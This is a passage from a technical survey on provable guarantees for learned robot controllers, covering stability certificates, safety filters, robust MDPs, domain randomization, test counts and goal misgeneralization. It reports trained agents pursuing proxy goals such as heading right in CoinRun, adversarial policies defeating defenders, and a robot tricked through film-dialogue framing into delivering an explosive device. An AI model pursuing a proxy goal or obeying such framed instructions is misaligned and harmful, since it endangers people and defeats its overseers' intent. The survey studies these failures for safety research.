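$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \sigma_i(x)\, V(x_i) < V(x)$$

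Here $x_i$ is the state after $i$ steps, and the weights $\sigma_i$ are non-negative and average at least one. In the example with the doubling lean, the usual one-step condition certifies stability for discount factors above 0.81. A two-step condition lowers this threshold to 0.62, and with longer horizons it approaches the true limit of 1/3.

For policies already trained by standard methods such as PPO and SAC, they added a neural network to the value function and trained it to meet the condition. They then tested the result on 10,000 random states of a pendulum and a million states of a cart that swings up a pole. Every state passed, which is strong evidence but not a proof. If a block of bad states spanned 4 per cent of the cart's state space in each of its four dimensions, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that none of the million tested states fell inside it.

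Long and colleagues have formal proofs only for controllers trained together with $V$. Looking three steps ahead instead of one roughly doubled the certified region on the pendulum, from 42.9 to 89.6, but enlarged it by only 10 per cent on the flat quadrotor. Current tools cannot yet verify existing policies together with their learned weights, so they cannot provide this kind of certificate for a walking robot trained with PPO. Long and colleagues also haven't tried the method on humanoids or dexterous hands.

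### The largest verified systems

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) verifies a controller for a full quadrotor model with ten numbers in its state, after less than ten minutes of training. The paper proves contraction, meaning that any two motions within a region get closer together, according to a learned measure of distance. Under an extra assumption about the physics, this also produces a controller that can follow any path the drone is physically able to fly, which is more useful than one that only returns to a fixed point.

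Proofs of convergence that use a system's actual equations currently appear to be limited to systems with about ten state variables. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) reported success with a quadrotor in three dimensions, but Yang and colleagues point out that its verification method requires engineers to replace the system's equations with a piecewise-linear approximation.

Harapanahalli and colleagues' test checks $2^n$ corner cases for a system with $n$ state variables, so ten variables require 1,024 checks. A humanoid with 25 joints has at least 50 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would require about $10^{15}$ checks. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the certified share of the state space for a standard linear controller fell from 60 per cent with two variables to 0.55 per cent with eight,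 and calls verification in high dimensions an open challenge for the whole field.

A controller can also work over a larger region than the one certified. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) finds this after certifying a network that holds an iron ball at a fixed height. The system has three state variables.

Engineers can avoid searching for a certificate if they build stability into the policy. *Robot Learning Ensuring Stability and Robustness to Irreversible Events* (Falco, 2025) describes robot arms whose networks learn the shape of an artificial energy landscape. The network's structure guarantees that the landscape is a bowl with its lowest point at the goal, and a learned damping term can only remove energy. The energy is therefore a Lyapunov function for every setting of the weights, even before training. However, the engineers must know the goal position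 in advance, and the arm can't learn skills that require a landscape that isn't a bowl.

### Overriding the policy near the edge

A safety filter removes the need to analyse the policy. It checks each command before the motors receive it and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state. The policy can be any network, including one with billions of parameters or an unintended goal, as long as the filter has a correct model of the physics and receives the robot's true state.

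One type of filter uses a barrier function $h$, which is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter accepts a command only if

$$h(x') \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x)$$

for some fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The robot may approach the edge, but it can't cross it.

Suppose the leaning robot would hit a shelf at any lean above 3. Let $h = 3 - |x|$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. At a lean of 1, the filter allows any outward push of up to 0.8. At a lean of 2.8, the next lean may be at most 2.9, so the motor has to push back with at least 0.46. If the policy outputs a push back of only 0.2, which would take the robot to 3.16 and into the shelf, the filter raises the push to 0.46.

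If the shelf is at 6 instead, $h = 6 - |x|$ doesn't work, because at a lean of 5.9 the robot hasn't hit the shelf but even the strongest push takes it to 6.08. Engineers have to find the states from which the robot can avoid the shelf forever, and reachability analysis does this by working backwards. From leans above 5.83, every command leads past 6, so the analysis removes these states. From leans above 5.69, every command leads to a state it has just removed, so it removes those too. Repeating this shrinks the safe set to leans of at most 5. The filter can then leave the policy alone unless a command would take the robot past 5.

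Reachability analysis can also run forwards, to find where a particular policy might take the robot. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) does this for a quadrotor whose state is six numbers. The quadrotor is controlled by a small neural network that learned to imitate a planner that avoids two obstacles. From a box of possible states, the method computes a region that is certain to contain the next state, and it can repeat this for several steps. The region includes some states the quadrotor can't reach, and this excess can accumulate with each step.

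Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller that plans a few steps ahead and accepts a plan only if it ends in a small region already known to be safe. This avoids computing the whole safe set. If the controller can't find a new plan at the next step, it can follow the rest of the old one. The researchers tested it in simulation on a pendulum and on a cart with a pole.

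A filter doesn't ensure that the robot does its task, because a policy that keeps outputting forbidden commands can leave the robot at the edge of the safe set indefinitely. Falco describes a remedy for a robot hand that turns an object between its fingers. A reflex takes over when the object starts to slip, because the hand can't pick up an object it has dropped. To make the policy trigger the reflex less often, training penalises the reflex's interventions as well as the error in the object's orientation. In the experiments, the interventions gradually became rarer.

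### What is lost when the model is learned

These proofs are about a model of the robot. If the model was learned from data, its errors can invalidate the proof without any sign of a problem. Suppose engineers estimate that the lean grows by 15 per cent per step when it actually grows by 20. Their analysis certifies leans up to 6.67. At a lean of 5.5, it predicts that a full push will bring the robot back to about 5.3, but the real robot goes to 5.6 and falls. An error of about 4 per cent in the growth factor (1.15 instead of 1.20) has made the certified region a third too large.

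Berkenkamp and colleagues deal with this by requiring the condition to hold for every model within a margin of uncertainty, so their guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the margin is right. Some verified systems have no such margin. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the physics of the flat quadrotor with a small network so that verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines. A proof for this benchmark covers the real equations only if someone also bounds the difference between them and the network.

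Camera images make the problem much worse, because they don't directly measure the robot's state. A filter can use a learned model of the images. One network compresses each image into a list of numbers, another predicts how a command will change the list, and a third estimates whether a list corresponds to a failure, such as a spilled cup. Reachability analysis then uses these lists instead of physical states.

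Each network adds a way for the filter to fail. The first may produce the same list for a full cup and an empty one if the gripper hides the water. The second may predict badly in a room that was absent from its training data, and the third may miss an unusual kind of spill. The lists are usually too long for an exact analysis, so engineers approximate the analysis as well. Such a filter can prevent many accidents, but the evidence that it works comes from tests. Formal proofs have so far only handled inputs as simple as the six lidar distances used by Yang and colleagues, who name images as a goal for future work.

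### What a set of states leaves out

Even a perfect model doesn't determine which states count as safe. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) covers a paper in *Science Robotics* arguing that fixed safety limits are no longer enough for robots controlled by large AI models. For example, the same arm movement could pour hot water safely into a mug or dangerously onto someone's hand. In another case, a user got a robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as film dialogue. A collision filter wouldn't have stopped the delivery, because the robot didn't need to hit anything.

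Engineers can answer part of this objection by including more in the state. If the state contains the position of the hand and the temperature of the water, "hot water above a hand" is an ordinary set of states. Rules about the past can work the same way. To keep a kitchen robot from touching salad after raw chicken without washing its gripper, engineers can add one number that records whether it has washed since touching the chicken. But each addition makes verification harder, and someone has to think of the danger first.

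A learned failure detector handles some dangers that people recognise but can't define, but it does so without a proof. The *Science Robotics* paper favours several layers of protection: explicit written rules for the AI model, checks at multiple stages of the system, and training data that include information about safety. None of these layers provides a mathematical guarantee, but they could still prevent more harm than a proof about collisions, because they apply to cases like the explosive device.

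The choice of states also determines whether a stability proof can reveal a wrong goal. For the corner-seeking mouse, the number of steps to the corner is a Lyapunov function that would certify the mouse in every maze. If engineers instead make the cheese the target and include its position in the state, no Lyapunov function exists for a mouse that comes to rest in an empty corner. A thorough search for violations would then find a level that distinguishes the two goals. The cheese's position is two numbers in a grid world, but a robot with a camera would first have to recognise the cheese, so the proof would again depend on a learned model.

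## Robustness to changed physics, new places and hostile inputs

Stability proofs and safety filters rely on a model of the robot, and a deployed robot soon meets conditions that the model leaves out. The floor may be wetter than in the simulator, the robot may be in an unfamiliar kitchen, or someone may try to make it fail. Each of these changes needs its own kind of guarantee, and a policy can have one without the others. None of these guarantees shows that the robot pursues the intended goal.

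### The worst physics in a stated set

Suppose engineers know a robot's physics only roughly. In a robust Markov decision process, they write down a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible dynamics and look for the policy with the best return under the worst member of the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P)$$

In a robust Markov decision process, a policy $\pi$ is evaluated by its lowest expected return $R(\pi,P)$ over a set of possible dynamics $P$, which give the probability of each next state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973. The set usually contains all dynamics within some distance of an estimate from data. If it contains the real dynamics with 95 per cent probability, the robot's expected return is no lower than the computed worst case with at least 95 per cent probability.

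Finding the worst dynamics can be extremely hard, even for a fixed policy. Grand-Clément shows this with a robot whose movement among $n$ places depends only on the dynamics. The robot earns 1 whenever it is at its starting place. Under the constraints in the proof, its return is lowest when it visits every other place exactly once before coming back. Deciding whether a given map of connections allows such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, for which no known method is fast on every map.

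The difficulty comes from links between states, because the dynamics at one place restrict the dynamics at the others. The problem becomes manageable if an imagined adversary can choose the dynamics separately for every state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits this result to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The worst-case value $v$ of the best policy then satisfies

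$$v(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

A program can start from any guess for $v$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 passes reduce the largest error by a factor of at least 100.

### The price of independence

Rectangularity makes the problem solvable by allowing combinations of dynamics that cannot occur. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres per second to a point 1 kilometre away and back. A wind of 5 metres per second blows along the route, but the engineers don't know in which direction. The headwind leg takes 200 seconds and the tailwind leg 67, so the trip takes 267 seconds in either case. An adversary that picks the wind separately at every state gives the drone a headwind both ways, so the trip takes 400 seconds. If the battery lasts 300 seconds, the robust policy keeps the drone on the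 ground, although the trip is possible in either wind.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) also argues that treating states as independent can be very conservative when the same few factors drive the dynamics everywhere. Friction, payload and wind are such factors, so the problem is common in robotics. Researchers still assume independence because it makes computation easier. For example, *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes rectangularity throughout.

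A robust policy may also need memory, which an ordinary Markov decision process never requires. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a cart shuttles between its base and one of two end points, only one of which gives a reward of 1. The cart's motor may be wired in reverse, so that the command "right" takes it left. Without memory, the best policy chooses left or right with equal probability at every departure, which guarantees a return of about 24.9 with $\gamma = 0.99$. A policy with memory can choose at random once and use the result to choose correctly from then on, which guarantees a return of about 49.3.

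The advantage disappears if the set also contains a loose connection that sends the cart to either end with equal probability, whatever the command. There is then nothing to learn, and no policy can guarantee more than 24.9. Adding this one possibility halves the guarantee, which gives engineers a reason to keep the set small. But if the set is too small, it may not include the real robot, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

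### Training on many simulators

Engineers usually train walking robots with domain randomization and rarely solve a robust Markov decision process. Before each training attempt, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as friction and mass, and the training algorithm searches for the policy with the best average return.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, analysed an idealised form of domain randomization in which one simulator in a set matches the real world exactly, but nobody knows which one. Training finds the policy with the best average return over the set, and the policy can use the full history of the current attempt. The sim-to-real gap is how far this policy's real-world return over $H$ steps falls short of the best possible.

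The gap grows at most in proportion to $\log^3 H$ if the set is finite and any two simulators differ clearly in at least one state and action. Otherwise it grows at most roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$, as long as the set is finite or the simulators vary smoothly. The loss per step therefore approaches zero as attempts get longer. Under the $\sqrt{H}$ bound, making an attempt 100 times as long cuts the maximum loss per step to about a tenth. The robot needs no real-world training data because it can use its first steps to work out which simulator it seems to be in and then act accordingly, which requires a policy with memory.

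Chen and colleagues assume an ergodic environment with a bound on the expected time to reach any state. They show that without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate. For example, if a robot can only find out how slippery the stairs are by falling down them, it learns this too late to prevent the fall.

Adding simulators can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a policy has an average regret of $\varepsilon$ over $M$ equally likely simulators. All of that regret could come from the one that matches the real world, so the real regret can be as high as $M\varepsilon$. With 1,000 simulators and an average regret of 0.001, this allows a regret of 1, which is the entire reward for delivering the cup. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) reports that the known bound for uniform randomization grows as $M^3 \log M$, so doubling the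 number of simulators makes it more than eight times as large. The paper studies a remedy that uses recorded data from the real robot to concentrate training on plausible simulators while keeping some variety.

Averaging over simulators can hide unsafe behaviour. Suppose a robot may cause at most 0.1 collisions per trip on average over ten simulators. A policy that never collides in nine of them and collides once on every trip in the tenth meets this limit, but the real world may resemble the tenth. For a limit like this, *SPiDR* (2025) derives an upper bound on the real-world collision rate and trains the policy to keep that bound within the limit. This guarantees safe transfer if the assumptions behind the bound hold.

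### What averaging does in linear control

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to design a controller for an unknown linear system after estimating the system from $N$ experiments. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact. Robust control minimises the worst-case excess cost over a region of plausible systems around the estimate, and domain randomization minimises the average cost over such a region.

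In one example, the state grows by 5 per cent per step and motor commands are heavily penalised. A controller designed for an estimated growth of 1 per cent removes only 4.24 per cent of the state per step, so the real state still grows by about 0.8 per cent per step and diverges. A controller designed for the largest growth in the plausible range is stable for every growth factor from 0.3 to 1.8.

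Averaging also protects against instability, because in this theory an unstable system has infinite cost, so a controller that fails to stabilise even 1 per cent of the sampled systems has an infinite average cost. Most robot training lacks this protection, because a simulated fall ends the attempt and adds only a finite cost. The policy with the best average return may therefore be one that falls in 1 per cent of the simulators.

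Fujinami and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the excess cost under domain randomization shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Up to a constant factor, domain randomization and certainty equivalence both match the best rate that any method can achieve. The bound for robust control also shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, but it can be larger by a factor of up to the number of unknown parameters. In simulations of a system with three state variables, domain randomization and robust control both stabilised the system after fewer experiments than certainty equivalence did, and domain randomization then improved faster than robust control. The researchers could prove an advantage with little data only for robust control.

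Their analysis assumes that the real system very probably lies within the randomized region. They acknowledge that engineers value domain randomization largely because it seems to work even when the simulator has the wrong form, which the theory doesn't explain. A later paper, *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), states that all known bounds on the sim-to-real gap require at least a finite set of actions. The results for linear control are an exception because they allow motor commands to take any value, but they don't cover the paper's nonlinear cart and pole.

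Training also has to find the controller with the best average cost. A companion paper, *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025), proves that policy gradient finds it if the sampled systems are similar enough. The condition is extremely strict. For the robot whose lean grows by 20 per cent per step, with a cost of $x^2 + u^2$, the growth factors in the sample may differ by at most about 0.00000005. This condition is sufficient but probably not necessary, so training may also succeed with a useful amount of variation, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

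The basic algorithm must start from a controller that stabilises every sampled system. Fujinami and colleagues remove this requirement by starting with a low discount factor, which gives little weight to the later costs of falling. If the leaning robot does nothing, its discounted cost is finite as long as $1.2^2\gamma < 1$, or $\gamma < 0.69$. Training can start with $\gamma$ in this range and raise it as the controller improves.

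Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, use a different algorithm, which computes a new controller at each iteration but moves only part of the way towards it, so that every sampled system stays stable. They prove that a small enough step always exists. To prove convergence to the global optimum, they have to assume a property of the average cost that researchers have established for a single system but not for arbitrary collections of systems.

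Both papers also require that one controller can stabilise all the systems. If the leaning robot's motor may have reversed wiring, no fixed gain can do this, because one wiring needs a gain between 0.2 and 2.2 and the other between −2.2 and −0.2. In less extreme cases, memory can help. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) extends the convergence result to policies that use a fixed number of past observations. Its training method gradually expands this memory, and it gives examples in which the memory helps one policy stabilise several systems. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding about memory, although their theory concerns finite sets of states and actions.

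### Robustness from acting at random

Some standard algorithms provide a little robustness without randomizing the simulator. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which includes soft actor-critic, rewards the policy for being unpredictable:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the policy's choice of action, and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the entropy's weight. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that maximising this objective protects a policy against certain changes to the reward and physics.

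Suppose a robot can push a puck to its goal by route A, with a reward of 2, or by route B, with a reward of 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning always takes A. With $\alpha = 1$, maximum-entropy learning takes A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27. Now let an adversary who knows the policy change the rewards to $\tilde r_A$ and $\tilde r_B$, subject to

$$e^{\,2-\tilde r_A} + e^{\,1-\tilde r_B} \le 4$$

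The adversary can reduce the reward of the policy that always takes A to about 0.61 by using its whole budget on that route. It has to divide its budget against the random policy, whose expected reward stays at 0.93 or more. No other policy has a better worst case under this constraint. When nobody interferes, the random policy has an expected reward of 1.73 instead of 2.

For changes in physics, the theorem gives a lower bound on the return under any permitted change:

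$$\text{return} \ \ge\ T\,e^{\,J(\pi;\,\bar r)}, \qquad \bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r + H(s'\mid s,a)$$

The policy has to maximise the substitute reward $\bar r$, which includes the randomness of the next state, instead of the reward $r$ that engineers care about. The theorem also requires $r$ to be positive at every step. A reward of 1 for delivering the cup and 0 otherwise doesn't qualify, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The set of permitted changes grows with the policy's entropy, so a small $\alpha$ gives little protection.

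Eysenbach and Levine's simulations support this last point. When they moved the puck mid-attempt, only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient still worked after large shifts. When they changed body masses, a large coefficient did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness. However, they measured the size of a change in an unusual way, and they don't know whether the protection extends to the sets of changes that control engineers normally use. The proof also applies only to a policy whose actions stay random, so it doesn't cover a robot whose engineers remove the randomness at deployment.

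An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proved that for any set of possible rewards, there is a single reward for which maximum-entropy learning finds the policy with the best worst case. But the proof constructs this reward from that policy, so engineers would have to solve the robust problem before they could use the reward.

### From training rooms to new rooms

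A robot can meet familiar physics in an unfamiliar room. PAC-Bayes bounds, which Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues applied to robot policies, limit how much worse a policy can do in new rooms than in its training rooms. Engineers draw $N$ rooms at random from the distribution of rooms in which the robot will work. Before looking at them, they choose a prior $P_0$, a probability distribution over policies. Training then produces another distribution $P$, from which the robot draws a policy for each attempt. If every attempt has a cost between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

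$$C_{\text{new}}(P)\ \le\ C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\left(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\right)}{2N}}$$

$C_{\text{train}}$ is the average cost in the training rooms and $C_{\text{new}}$ is the expected cost in a new one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far training has moved the policies away from the prior. If the prior is spread evenly over 1,000 policies and training selects one, the divergence is $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9. The divergence grows as training tailors the policy more closely to the rooms it has seen. The probability $\delta$ allows for the chance that the training rooms were unusually easy.

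For example, let the training cost be 0.05, the divergence 10 and $\delta$ 0.01. The bound on the expected cost is then about 0.15 with 1,000 training rooms and 0.08 with 10,000. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, a robot trained in 10,000 rooms may still collide on up to about 8 per cent of its trips in new rooms. A neural network with millions of weights can easily have a divergence in the thousands. With 1,000 rooms, the bound then exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, so engineers need a good prior, for example from earlier training on separate rooms.

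The guarantee applies to rooms from the same distribution as the training rooms. If those rooms come from a simulator, it covers new simulated rooms, and extending it to a real building requires a separate argument about physics and images. Training for minimax expected regret instead gives a guarantee that covers every mix of the levels in a stated set, but not levels outside that set.

### What a number of trials can prove

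Engineers can test a finished policy without a theory of how training produced it. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $p$, engineers need enough trials without failure that $(1-p)^n$ is at most 5 per cent. The table also gives the time this takes at two minutes per trial.

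| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

A single failure raises the requirement for 0.1 per cent from 2,995 to about 4,740 trials.

The trials must come from the same distribution as deployment. If all 2,995 take place in one kitchen, they show how often the robot fails in that kitchen but very little about other kitchens. To cover other kitchens, engineers would have to sample those too. The policy also has to stay the same, because updating its network can change any of its behaviour, and the old trials would not test the new policy.

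Simulation can reduce the number of real trials if engineers measure how often it is wrong. They run the policy in many simulated scenes, repeat some of these scenes with the real robot, and correct the simulated success rate by the average difference between the paired results. For example, a policy might succeed in 85 per cent of simulated scenes and 80 per cent of real ones, with only the simulated attempt succeeding in 6 per cent of pairs and only the real one in 1 per cent. Engineers can easily run many simulated trials, so most of the remaining error comes from the correction. The variance of the correction is 0.0675 per pair, compared with 0.16 per trial when using real trials alone, so the engineers need only about 42 per cent as many real trials for the same precision.

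This helps much less with rare failures. To show that the simulator wrongly predicts success in fewer than 0.1 per cent of scenes, engineers again need 2,995 pairs without such an error. They can use the simulator to choose which scenes to test, but not to show that its own errors are rare.

Engineers also tend to test many versions of a policy. If every version is unsafe and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64 per cent. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) addresses this problem for policies trained in simulation and then deployed. Its method, Dejavu, tests every candidate before allowing it to act and reuses data from earlier tests and deployments. It divides a fixed allowance for error among all the tests, so a single guarantee covers an unlimited number of deployments.

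If the total allowance were 5 per cent and each test received half the share of the one before, the tenth test would get about 0.005 per cent. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent at that level takes about 9,900 trials without failure. Dejavu eases this by passing a successful test's share on to later tests. The paper reports that an older method, high-confidence policy improvement, loses its guarantee after the first deployment if it reuses data across deployments.

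### Opponents who choose the circumstances

Random trials cannot establish safety against an opponent who can deliberately set up the one scene in a thousand in which the robot fails.

Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, studied physically realistic opponents, which cannot change the defender's network or sensor readings and can only act in the environment they share with it. Everything the defender observes is therefore natural. Gleave used reinforcement learning to train adversaries against frozen defenders that had learned by playing against copies of themselves, a method meant to make them robust to opponents. The adversaries reliably beat state-of-the-art defenders in simulated robotics games, and also beat Go programs that play better than any human.

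The adversary doesn't have to be a strong player in general. Gleave found a non-transitive relationship in the robotics games, as in rock-paper-scissors, where beating an opponent doesn't imply beating everyone that opponent beats. A policy can therefore score well on average against ordinary opponents and still lose reliably to a particular one. Similarly, a delivery robot that has passed every test with ordinary pedestrians could still fail reliably around one who behaves adversarially.

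Gleave also tested defences. Adversarial training, in which the defender practises against the adversary, was ineffective. Training with a population of opponents did not prevent the attack, but forced the attacker to use more computing power. Go programs that searched through more possible moves before playing were harder to exploit. A small walking controller can't use this defence because it doesn't plan ahead, and a robot with a planner would have to finish the search in the time it has to react.

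Randomness helped against a simpler adversary. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots to insert a peg into a hole, then used a search program to find the worst direction in which to move the hole. Ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded almost every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 to 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, apparently because it had learned many routes to the hole instead of one, and at larger shifts both failed. The defence therefore worked against an adversary whose changes stayed within a small, fixed limit, whereas Gleave's adversaries could respond to the defender throughout a game.

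Even an unskilled adversary may be able to defeat a vision-language-action model. Moving the objects on the table slightly made two of the models in Kadam and Parsa's survey fail completely, and anyone who can reach the table can do that. The models also take instructions in ordinary language, so people can interfere through what they tell the robot to do, as in the case of the explosive device.

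A safety filter can limit the damage from such attacks, but only if it has an accurate estimate of the robot's state. If it gets that estimate from the same camera images the policy uses, an attack on those images may cause both to fail. Separate sensors and fixed limits on the motors' speed and force avoid this dependence. These measures can keep an arm from hitting someone hard, but they can't stop it from handing that person the wrong bottle.

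## Keeping the intended goal when the environment changes

A robot can cope with a slippery floor and an unfamiliar kitchen and still pursue the wrong goal. The best-known example of this failure comes from CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO to play CoinRun from screen images. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which ends the level. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random reachable place. The agents still played skilfully, but they usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds.

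The training levels varied widely in layout, so the agents learned to handle obstacles they had never seen. But the coin was always at the right end of the level, so heading right worked just as well as heading for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents missed it far less often, and higher percentages reduced the misses further.

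A little variation in the training environment isn't always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In a maze experiment, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a square region in the top-right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

They also worked out how often a CoinRun agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Even agents that had never trained with a misplaced coin touched the coin more often than this, so they had not ignored it completely.

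### When better skills do more harm

Suppose the cup-carrying arm has learned to put cups in one corner of the table, and a new kitchen has a hot stove in that corner. An arm with a proven success rate of 99 per cent will put nearly all the cups on the stove, whereas one that completes only half its movements will put half of them there. Robustness to disturbances makes this worse, because a controller that returns to its target after an accidental push will also return after the owner pushes the arm away from the stove.

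*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured targets in the right order. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot sometimes showed the way, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the order. The researchers then introduced partners that moved at random or visited the targets in the worst possible order. The better an agent is at following a partner that uses the worst order, the more penalties it collects. The agent's observations included its latest reward, so it had information that something was going wrong.

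### Why ordinary training permits a proxy goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about when training can produce a policy that pursues a proxy. They call a level $C$-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy loses more than $C$ there under the intended goal. In all the other levels they consider, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. The share of $C$-distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and rises to $\beta$ in deployment.

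The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that training stops somewhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies

$$\text{regret in training} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{regret in deployment} > \beta C$$

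The proof constructs this policy. In every level, $\pi$ does what is best for the proxy, losing more than $C$ in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others. One policy can do this because it observes which level it is in. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$.

For example, suppose $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, every deployment level is distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy loses more than 0.8 in each. The policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, within the tolerance of 0.02, but more than 0.8 in deployment.

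The condition $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ is sufficient but not necessary. If pursuing the proxy lowers the return by just over 0.8 in each distinguishing level, the policy stays within the tolerance until these levels make up nearly 2.5 per cent of training.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't establish how likely training is to find it. The free energy formula gives one reason to expect training to find it, since a proxy that needs a simpler network can be more probable for a long time.

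When $\alpha$ is zero, even perfect optimisation in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation. In some situation outside training, however, every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly by the first. The proof takes an agent that is highly capable of pursuing the second goal everywhere. Because its behaviour in training is also optimal for the first goal, a training process that accepts any capable, optimal agent may produce it. In the new situation, the agent fails at the first goal because it pursues the second so well.

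### Training on the worst mix of levels

The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is the guarantee for minimax expected regret from the first section, where an adversary picks the worst mix of levels. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, then for every mix $\Lambda$ of the stated levels,

$$V(\pi;\Lambda) \ \ge\ \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda) - \varepsilon$$

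where $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on that mix. The theorem excludes the policy from the example above, because an adversary would train it only on distinguishing levels, where it loses more than 0.8. It doesn't matter how rare these levels were originally, and the designers don't need to know what the proxy is.

Conversely, any policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every mix must have a worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Other training methods may also find such a policy. If the adversary misses the highest regret by up to $\eta$, the guaranteed maximum loss rises to $\varepsilon + \eta$.

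The adversary has to maximise regret. In a robust Markov decision process, the adversary instead minimises return, which it can do in a maze by choosing levels where walls cut off the cheese. Every policy earns zero return in these levels, so the mouse learns nothing from them. Their regret is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested adversaries that minimise return. For most training mixes, about 80 per cent of the levels these adversaries kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary levels. The resulting agents did badly even in levels where the proxy and the intended goal agreed.

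The guarantee is weaker if the policy can't observe the whole level, as is usual for robots. Suppose that in some rooms the cup is behind one of two closed doors, and the robot earns 1 for opening the right door and 0 for opening the wrong one. If each door is equally likely, every policy has an expected regret of at least 0.5. Once the robot's regret in all other rooms is at most 0.5, improving there no longer lowers the worst case. The theorem then guarantees only that the loss is at most $0.5 + \varepsilon$, even in a deployment where the cup is always visible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement by Beukman and colleagues (2024) that could address this by continuing to reduce regret in the remaining levels.

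### Three maze tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed mix, with two environment design methods that choose levels with high estimated regret. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as reference points. The table shows roughly how large this share had to be before domain randomization stopped producing agents that pursued the proxy.

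| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10% |

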